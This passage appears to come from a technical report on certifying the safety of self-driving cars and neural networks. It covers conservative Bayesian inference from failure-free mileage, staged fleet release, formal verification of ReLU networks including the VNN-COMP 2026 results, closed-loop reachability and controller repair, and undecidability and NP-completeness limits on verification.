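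By then, people were using Littlewood and Strigini's argument to support conclusions the two disagreed with. Some engineers concluded that putting probabilities on design faults was self-deception, and others cited the infeasibility of the 10⁻⁹ demonstration as proof that aviation had been right not to require it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between two certification methods requires judging how often systems that pass each one will fail, which is a judgement about probability. The reply is sound, but an assessor still needs a way to combine a judgement made before testing with the test results.

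### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is the standard way to estimate a failure rate from test results. The assessor starts with a "prior", which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it on the results. No assessor has enough evidence to justify a complete prior, so parts of it have to be made up. When a test produces few failures or none, those parts can determine the answer.

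Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the assessor states only 90% confidence that the car's death rate is no more than ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. The claim to be tested is that the car's rate is no more than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Infinitely many priors fit the stated belief, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after a failure-free test.

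That prior has only two points. The 90% sits at exactly ε, because among the rates the belief allows, this one makes a clean record least likely. The other 10% sits just above p, where the car is unacceptable but has the best chance of looking safe. None of it sits between ε and p, since a car there would satisfy the claim. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence, then after n miles without a death the confidence in the claim is at least

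θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

which is 69 million miles when θ is 0.9, against 275 million in the RAND calculation. Odds make the saving easier to see. The assessor begins at 9 to 1 in favour of the car and needs to reach 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. The same formula shows how much the answer depends on the starting belief.

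| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The method shows how much of the conclusion comes from the test and how much from the assessor's prior belief, which an ordinary Bayesian calculation can hide. It doesn't make testing more powerful, since someone with 95% prior confidence needs no road test.

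The 69 million figure therefore depends on having good grounds for being 90% sure, before any driving on public roads, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting this confidence from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Waymo describes its own checking layer as AI-based, so it may not be able to use this approach. Zhao and colleagues call the problem of justifying such strong beliefs unsolved.

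The method also requires far more miles after a death. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can always burst. Once someone has died, the least favourable prior moves the 90% belief down to that rate, at which a death would be extremely unlikely. The death is then strong evidence that the car is unacceptable. With the same 90% belief, their formula raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, while the RAND method raises it from 275 million to 435 million.

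A failure-free record of any length cannot support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the system is better than that. The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who reuses one claim's least favourable prior for another claim will err towards optimism.

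### Releasing a fleet in stages

A company can also make a smaller claim. Bishop and colleagues use the probability of no accident over a limited amount of future driving, rather than a death rate over the fleet's whole life. The company operates a few cars first, uses their accident-free record to justify operating more, and repeats the process. The "confidence horizon" is the distance the fleet can still cover before the worst-case chance of an accident reaches the maximum the authority accepts.

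Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the taxi's software will never cause a serious crash, but has no idea how often it would crash if that is wrong. Before the first mile, the chance of a serious crash could be as high as 10% over any distance. After a million clean miles, the worst-case chance is 2.6% over the next million and 7.3% over the next ten million. The risk falls because a crash rate high enough to endanger the next million miles would probably have caused a crash in the first million. An authority that accepts a 2.6% risk at each stage could therefore let the fleet double its total mileage each time.

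The horizon is a distance, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If each taxi drives 50,000 miles a year, 200 taxis cover ten million miles in a year, and 400 taxis cover the same distance in six months.

The first stage is the weak point because the public is exposed to the full 10% and the company has no road record, so that stage has to rest on other evidence. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that a company may have to release a car while its safety is still uncertain. They would allow this if the *expected* level of safety is acceptable and the company can be relied on to use feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. But acting on feedback usually means changing the software, and the failure-free record was built with the old version.

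### New software and new streets

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car must drive after its system is changed. In their calculation, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in the earlier example, and the company then installs a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million.

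The last figure is more than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the old version was safe but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version even increase the number the new one needs, because a very long failure-free record suggests that the old version was close to perfect, a standard the new one could easily fail to match.

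99% certainty is hard to justify for a retrained network, because retraining can change it so much. Zhao and colleagues give one reason to treat the failure rate as constant through updates: the car's safety may depend mostly on a safety subsystem that the updates leave unchanged. But they call this a first approximation, because a new planner makes new kinds of error for the subsystem to catch.

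A change of conditions has a similar effect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the remaining doubt is whether winter is a fair guide to summer. A company moving from summer to winter would be in a worse position, since it would have no good reason to be 90% confident that winter is no more dangerous.

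### Clustered failures and incomplete records

The calculations so far assume that each mile or decision is independent of the others. Real failures cluster, as when low sun blinds a camera for a whole street. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous execution failed, and let the assessor specify how much they doubt independence. In their model, if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, accumulating failure-free executions eventually lowers that confidence.

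The reason is that a long run without failures has two possible explanations: the system is reliable, or it is unreliable but has been in a long easy stretch, such as months of dry weather. A longer run gives more support to whichever explanation makes long runs most likely, and when failures are strongly clustered, that can be the unreliable system. The effect does not require much clustering. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites results showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

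The records can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Whether the log distinguishes between these two types of failure makes no difference to the safety assessment if no failures have occurred, but it can make an enormous difference after a single failure.

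Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the original claim, while one who also knows the type of failure may need 10 trillion more. The reason, as with the first death, is that a good monitor might almost never make that particular error, so seeing it is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make that error, no number of correct decisions is enough to regain that confidence.

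Leaving out the failure type therefore makes the result more optimistic, even when the method is conservative. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with an incomplete log calculate the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and use the lowest.

It can also be hard to tell whether a failure happened. If the monitor brakes and the taxi hits nothing, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to estimate, usually in simulation, what the taxi and everyone around it would have done without the braking, and any error in that estimate carries over into the failure count.

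## Mathematical proof about neural networks and the systems they control

Road tests check the taxi's software only on the inputs it happens to meet, so a rare failure can stay hidden for millions of miles. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a whole region at once. For a neural network f, it establishes a statement of the form

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

where X is a stated region of inputs and Y is a stated set of acceptable outputs. Such a proof needs no failure rate or confidence level, but it covers nothing outside X.

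The property that researchers have studied most is adversarial robustness. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a trained network misclassify it, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) recount in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A robustness proof rules out such changes around one particular image. Let x⁰ be a photograph that the taxi's detector correctly labels "pedestrian". The detector is robust at x⁰ if

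|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i ⟹ "pedestrian" still gets the highest score

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and typical tests let each one change by up to 1, 2 or 8. Trying every altered image is infeasible because even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by 1, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

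### Two neurons by hand

Suppose a tiny network receives two estimates of the distance to the car ahead, c from the camera and r from the radar, both between 20 and 30 metres. It outputs how far they disagree, using two of the max(0, …) neurons described earlier, which engineers call ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, c − r)

h₂ = max(0, r − c)

y = h₁ + h₂

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 12. The simplest method passes the input ranges through the network one operation at a time. The difference c − r lies between −10 and 10, and so does r − c. Each neuron turns negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 10, and y lies between 0 and 20. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 20, the camera's estimate would have to be both 10 metres above the radar's and 10 metres below it. The calculation allows this because it keeps a separate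 range for each neuron and doesn't track how the two are related.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers the relationship. If c ≥ r, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 10, so y is at most 10. If c < r, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 10, so y is again at most 10. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 10, which proves the property.

A better bounding method can avoid the split. Write z for c − r. Between z = −10 and z = 10, the neuron's output max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 10)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. In the same way, h₂ never rises above (−z + 10)/2. When the two lines are added, z cancels:

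y ≤ (z + 10)/2 + (−z + 10)/2 = 10

The lines are still approximations. At z = 0 each gives 5, although the neuron outputs 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network. The strongest tools therefore alternate between the two methods. They compute linear bounds and, if these are too loose, split a neuron or an input range and bound each part again. Each neuron they split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Most never arise, because many neurons receive only positive or only negative inputs throughout the region. A good bound can also settle a large group of cases at once.

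### Exact and approximate verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every property, where a counterexample is an input that violates the property. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex, an early exact verifier, as both sound and complete. Reluplex first solves the network's weighted sums as ordinary linear equations and handles the ReLU neurons only when necessary, which lets it ignore many of them.

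Approximate verifiers give up either soundness or completeness for speed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the matter. This method is sound but incomplete. Another tool, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs it finds, and may report a property as true if it finds no counterexample. This method is unsound because the worst input may lie between the samples. If a tool returns "unknown", an assessor can still look for evidence elsewhere. A false proof is much worse, because a proof is meant to let the assessor stop looking for failures.

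### ACAS Xu

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn when another aircraft approaches. Its developers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes according to *Reluplex* (2017). Researchers proposed replacing the table with neural networks a thousand times smaller. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (Bak and Tran, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022). Each has 300 neurons and outputs one of five advisories, which are no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

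The networks are unusually well suited to proof because they have only five inputs: a distance, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can therefore define a situation, such as an intruder directly ahead and approaching, by giving a range for each input, and require the network to advise a turn for all values in those ranges. Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, wrote ten properties of this kind. Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. Verification originally took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools each solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

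### The 2026 competition

The main track of that competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, on networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some sets show how much the difficulty varies.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
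| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the winner's share falls to 91%. The people who propose the problems also choose the size of the region X, and some regions for the 138-million-parameter network let only a single pixel vary. A network's size isn't a good guide to difficulty, as the winner failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain operations that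 are harder to bound than ReLU neurons, and the proposers had already removed the images that a basic bounding method could handle.

The traffic-sign results matter most for driving. Two of the three classifiers identify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet the winner found small changes that fooled the networks in 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved robustness in any of the 45. Developers can train networks to be robust, but this lowers their ordinary accuracy. One classifier trained to withstand changes of 8 in each colour value correctly identified 57% of a standard set of small photographs, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answer as both correct and robust for only 35% of the images.

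Results were better for object detection. In one set of problems, entrants had to determine whether at least one of a simplified detector's boxes would still find the object after any small change to a 52-by-52-pixel image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set whose designers hid counterexamples where common search methods rarely find them. Wrong answers can also go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but it made ten errors elsewhere. The transformer set's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they left out most of the images with counterexamples.

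Rounding also makes verification results less certain, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round each result. An output very close to the limit can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the hardware. Ladner and colleagues would like future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that an assessor could rely on a small checker instead of a large verifier. This would be even more useful now that people use AI to write verifiers. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

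### From the network to the vehicle

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single decision, and none specifies that the aircraft will not collide. But the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the networks' next inputs. Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft together as a closed loop. They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

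Bak and Tran started from the collisions, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. They rounded each state to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on all the relevant ones. If a chain of states leads back to an encounter that begins outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles, the rounded system can cause a collision. They made the grid finer until they found collisions that the original, unrounded system also causes. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

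Most closed-loop tools work forwards and compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its starting states within a given time. Suppose the taxi is between 40 and 41 metres from a stopped car and travelling at 10 to 11 m/s. A verifier bounds the network's output and shows that the taxi brakes at between 2 and 3 m/s² throughout this region. After one second, the speed is between 7 and 9 m/s and the distance is between 30 and 32.5 metres. These ranges form a new box, and the verifier repeats the calculation from there. If no box includes a collision, the taxi is safe for the period covered. If a later box also fits entirely inside an earlier one, the taxi can be safe for all time, which is the forward invariance described earlier.

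Each box contains states that cannot occur. A taxi that is only 30 metres away after the first second must have started at 11 m/s and braked at 2 m/s², so its speed is 9 m/s, but the box also allows 7 m/s. This over-approximation keeps the method sound, but the boxes can grow until they include a collision that the real taxi would never have. Computing the exact set is impossible in general, so tools reduce the over-approximation by using more flexible shapes than boxes and splitting the starting region.

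The problems these tools tackle are still small. Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 such problems. In one, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons must keep its distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake at 2 m/s², less than a third of the deceleration in a hard stop.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers have to decide what to change. Blocking the last command before the crash may be too late, as with the taxi 5 metres from the wall, while retraining alters the controller everywhere and can create new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents ReachECO, a procedure that uses the failed analysis to find the commands that need changing.

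It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one command throughout each cell. The verifier then doesn't have to bound any neurons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Propagate boxes forward until one of them can lead to a collision.
2. Try other commands from that box, and record any that keep the car safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and look for a command after which the car can stay safe for one step longer. Keep a list of states from which no command helps.
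4. Choose one command per cell that satisfies all the recorded requirements, stay close to the original controller, and verify again.

The repair is a small table of corrections that leaves every other command unchanged. Any controller that ReachECO returns comes with a proof of safety, but the procedure may stop without returning one.

In a cruise-control test, ReachECO repaired five trained controllers and proved all of them safe for unlimited time. The repair took 2 seconds on average and changed 8% of the controllers' commands when ReachECO was given the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. It took 19 seconds and changed 13% when ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, with full braking as the only alternative. Retraining the same kind of controller on failures a verifier found took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Another retraining method, which was also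 not given the unavoidable-crash states, never produced a controller that avoided every collision in testing.

A docking test was much larger, with more than 850 time steps. No tool in the 2025 competition had certified its entire starting region. ReachECO certified three controllers over a larger region in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, but the worst, which had been safe from only 76% of simulated starts, needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

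The third test, a car steering around two obstacles, shows most clearly what proof can add to testing. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, which supports a failure rate below about 0.3% by the zero-failure calculation. But the verifier found a possible collision after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells, and Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the danger there may have been real but rare, or only a result of the over-approximation.

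All three systems have few state variables, and the researchers name larger systems as the main challenge. The controllers also receive positions and speeds as numbers, whereas a driverless taxi has to estimate them from sensor data.

### "Pedestrian" has no formula over pixels

The lack of a complete specification for "pedestrian", described earlier, is also an obstacle to proof, because a proof about pedestrians needs a formula for the set of all images that contain one. *Science of Safe AI* observes that properties with this kind of everyday meaning typically have no analytical form. Proofs of robustness don't need such a formula because they start from photographs that a person has labelled, but they therefore don't cover pedestrians who look unlike anyone in those photographs.

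The region around each photograph also poorly matches the changes that occur on a street. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, some colour values along the edge of the coat may change by 200, far beyond the usual limit of 8. One set of competition problems covers camera movement, but only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a taxi at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

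One approach is to let a second neural network define the images. A generative model takes a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, plus some that represent the surroundings, and produces a camera image. Engineers connect it to the network under test to form one combined network that takes these numbers as input, so they can write a property about distances. In one set of competition problems, the property is that a network's estimate of the distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Of the 21 problems, the winner proved the property in 8, found counterexamples in 12, and left one unresolved. It resolved all 60 problems in another set, which connects a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

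These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover heavy spray if the generator never produces it. In the distance problems, four numbers represent everything about the scene except the distance, and the images are at most 64 pixels wide. Whether the generated images represent real streets well enough has to be judged statistically, so the approach narrows the specification gap but doesn't close it.

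Another reply leaves the pixels out of the proof. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that safety requirements concern the positions and movements of objects. They propose a written contract for the perception system, which lists the conditions the system needs, such as light and sensor quality, and the accuracy it should deliver under those conditions. The contract for the taxi might allow an error of 2 metres in the distance to an obstacle. The taxi needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a controller that brakes when the estimate falls to 23 metres is provably safe as long as the contract holds.

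This approach sensibly uses proof for the braking and measurement for the camera. But as Zheng and colleagues make clear, a contract guarantees nothing on its own. The evidence that the detector meets it is statistical, with all the difficulties of testing for rare failures. A bound on distance error also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian altogether. Zheng and colleagues want the perception system to report "unknown" when its conditions fail, but it may not detect that they have failed.

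### The model and the world

A closed-loop proof is about equations that the real vehicle may not follow. The unlimited-time proofs for cruise control are correct, but they assume that the car ahead never changes speed, so they don't cover one that brakes. Engineers can add braking to the model, then worn tyres, sensor delay and a cyclist who cuts in, but each addition enlarges the reachable set and makes the proof harder. If they allow everything that could physically happen, including a child running out at any moment, a taxi may be provably safe only if it barely moves.

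The gap can matter less for a counterexample than for a proof of safety. Bak and Tran's assumptions all favoured the aircraft, so the collisions they found are strong evidence against the networks. If they had proved the system safe under those assumptions, the proof would have provided little evidence about flights with noisy sensors or an intruder that turns.

The most ambitious programme for dealing with this gap covers AI systems in general, not only vehicles. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers supply a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. If the world model includes uncertainty, the proof may limit the probability of harm without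 ruling it out.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about the physical world are unattainable because the world is too complex to model accurately and nobody can measure its starting state in enough detail. Supporters of formal verification can answer that every safety argument relies on some model of the world, and that assessors can at least examine a written one. That is a good reason to write the model down, though it may still be inaccurate.

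The case for the programme is strongest for the taxi's braking and steering, where the physics is simple and engineers can measure how far the vehicle departs from the equations, and weakest for the behaviour of other people. Verifiers have improved quickly, but even a better one cannot detect whether the world model has left out something like a child behind a parked van.

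## Theorems on the limits of verification

When a verifier returns "unknown", a faster computer or a better bounding method may be enough to get an answer. For some questions, though, mathematicians have proved that no method can always succeed. These theorems don't show that certifying a learned system is impossible. That conclusion confuses three different limits. Some questions have no algorithm that answers every case correctly. Others have one, but it can take too long to be useful. And some depend on facts about the world that the available data don't settle, however powerful the computer.

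### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem applies to whether a braking program ever releases the brakes at the wrong moment, because that is a property of the program's behaviour. It does not apply to whether the program contains an if-statement, which is easy to check because it concerns only the program's text.

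The theorem builds on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a tool could decide, for every braking program, whether it ever releases the brakes wrongly. For any program P, one could write a braking program that holds the brakes on, runs P, and releases the brakes wrongly if P stops. Checking that braking program with the tool would reveal whether P stops, so by Turing's proof no such tool can exist.

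Rice's theorem assumes that a verification tool must give a correct answer for every program and that programs can use unlimited memory. It doesn't rule out a tool that sometimes stops without an answer.

A single pass through a neural network avoids the problem because the network does a fixed number of calculations. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that an algorithm can decide any property of a ReLU network that can be written with linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs. The question becomes undecidable for recurrent networks, which carry memory from one input to the next, if the input sequence can be any length.

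The same difficulty arises for a controller in a closed loop, since each command affects its next input. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this with a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose programs can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it stops. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that takes in the current line number and the two counters and outputs their next values, which the "vehicle" feeds back to the network. If the unsafe states are those in which the program has reached its last line, the system becomes unsafe exactly when the program stops, so no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. The proof needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

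Running this system will eventually reveal the danger if there is one, but otherwise the run never ends and the tester never learns that the system is safe.

The problem is older than neural controllers. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; first presented in 1995) studies systems that switch between a finite number of modes while quantities such as speed or temperature change continuously. In its example, the water in a tank falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with a valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second with it in the other. An algorithm can decide which states are reachable if all the continuous quantities are ordinary clocks. Adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, makes the question undecidable.

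According to *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999), reachability is decidable for systems of clocks if the times at which they may switch modes are fractions, but undecidable if those times can involve both 1 and √2. No physical clock could distinguish √2 seconds from a sufficiently close fraction, so this undecidability comes from the infinite precision of the mathematical model.

### Questions that can take too long

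Finite memory makes Schilling and Zimmermann's question decidable. If the line number and both counters are 32-bit numbers, the system has 2⁹⁶ possible states. Within that many steps, it must either reach the last line or repeat a state and so loop forever. But at a billion steps per second, running that many steps could take 2.5 trillion years.

A time limit also helps. Suppose a controller with 100 ReLU neurons makes ten decisions a second, and linear equations describe the vehicle's motion between decisions. Engineers can then represent five seconds of driving as one network containing 50 copies of the controller, and verify that network. It has 5,000 ReLU neurons, each of which can be on or off, so there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases, a number with more than 1,500 digits.

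Better algorithms avoid most of these cases in practice, but there is strong reason to doubt that any can do so for every network, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

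The proof turns a logic puzzle into a neural network. In the puzzle, called 3SAT, someone has to choose "true" or "false" for each of several variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". For example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)

Setting A to true and the others to false solves this one, but with hundreds of variables the number of combinations becomes enormous. The network for the puzzle has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and works as follows:

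1. To negate a variable a, it computes 1 − a.
2. For each clause, it adds up the three values to get s and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s). The result is 0 if all three are false, and 1 if at least one is true.
3. It adds up the clause results to get y, the number of clauses that hold.

With A true and the others false, s is 1 in both clauses, so y is 2 and the puzzle is solved. If C is also true, s is 2 in the first clause and 0 in the second, so y is only 1.

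One gap remains, because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The network therefore has an extra output for each variable:

z = max(0, a − ½) + max(0, ½ − a) − ½

The two max terms add up to the distance between a and ½, so z is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. We can ask a verifier whether any input makes y equal to the number of clauses and every z equal to 0. Such an input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network is not much bigger than the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP.

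*Reluplex* included an earlier version of this proof, but its check for true-or-false inputs mistakenly accepted 0.5. If every input is 0.5, s is 1.5 in every clause, so every clause appears to hold even when the puzzle has no solution. Sälzer and Lange (2021) corrected the check in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, using the formula for z above.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the verification problem is in NP. *Reluplex* had treated the bad input itself as the solution to check, without showing that it could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead specify which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, which leaves a linear problem that can be solved quickly. Verification is therefore fast if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows. Restricting the network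 to one hidden layer and one output still leaves the problem NP-hard.

Anyone can confirm that a network is unsafe by running it once on a counterexample, but showing that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, according to Bollig. Computer scientists generally expect that some true statements of this kind have no short proof. The checkable proofs that the organisers of the 2026 competition want from verifiers may therefore sometimes be very long.

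NP-completeness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. For example, three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition.

The table shows how much the answer depends on what engineers allow in the system.

| System | Can an algorithm always decide whether it reaches a bad output or state? |
|---|---|
| Network with no ReLU neurons, only weighted sums | Yes, quickly |
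| ReLU network, one pass | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |
| ReLU controller with a linear vehicle model, fixed number of steps | Yes, but it can take exponentially long |
| ReLU controller, unlimited time and exact numbers | No |
| Clocks that switch modes at fractional times | Yes |
| The same clocks with one stopwatch | No |

According to Bollig, it is unknown whether an algorithm can decide every property in his specification language when networks may also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid. This question is equivalent to an old problem that Alfred Tarski posed about the exponential function.

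### An incompleteness claim from 2026

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* for a limit that would apply even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

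Hasan represents one decision of an AI system as a string x that records the input, the output and the safety policy. Hasan's theorem applies to any formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently large n, such a theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the theory could prove that some string x has a complexity of more than n bits, where n is a billion. A program could then search the theory's proofs until it found this one, and print x. The program would need to contain only the rules of the theory, a search procedure and the number n, which might take 10,000 bits in total. The complexity of x would then be at most 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof that it is more than a billion.

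The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision above a given complexity. The theory cannot prove that a decision is above that complexity, as Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974, but compliance may still be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that the taxi must brake whenever its distance estimate is below 23 metres. The record of a decision may include a camera image with millions of unpredictable bits, but checking compliance takes only one comparison and a look at the brake command. A verifier can do this for every record, and the assessor doesn't need to know how complex the image is.

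Hasan's conclusion does hold for policies so complicated that no algorithm can recognise every compliant decision, but this follows from the definition of such a policy and requires no argument about complexity.

Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each decision. This can be useful, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, but it would not avoid the claimed limit. Under Hasan's definitions, a verifier can certify any decision that has a proof of compliance in the verifier's theory, so a decision it cannot certify has no such proof to attach.

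### Questions the data cannot settle

Even a computer with unlimited speed and memory could not work out from a self-driving taxi's design how often children run out from behind parked vans. If the test records fit both a low rate and a dangerously high one, the developers need more observations.

The same limit applies to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a detector warns the taxi when an image differs from its summer training images, and gives a false alarm on no more than 1% of summer images. Suppose also that 70% of winter images follow exactly the same pattern as the summer ones, while the other 30% look different. Even if the detector catches every image that looks different, it can flag at most

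30% + 70% × 1% = 30.7%

of winter images. In general, for any detector that judges one image at a time,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + D

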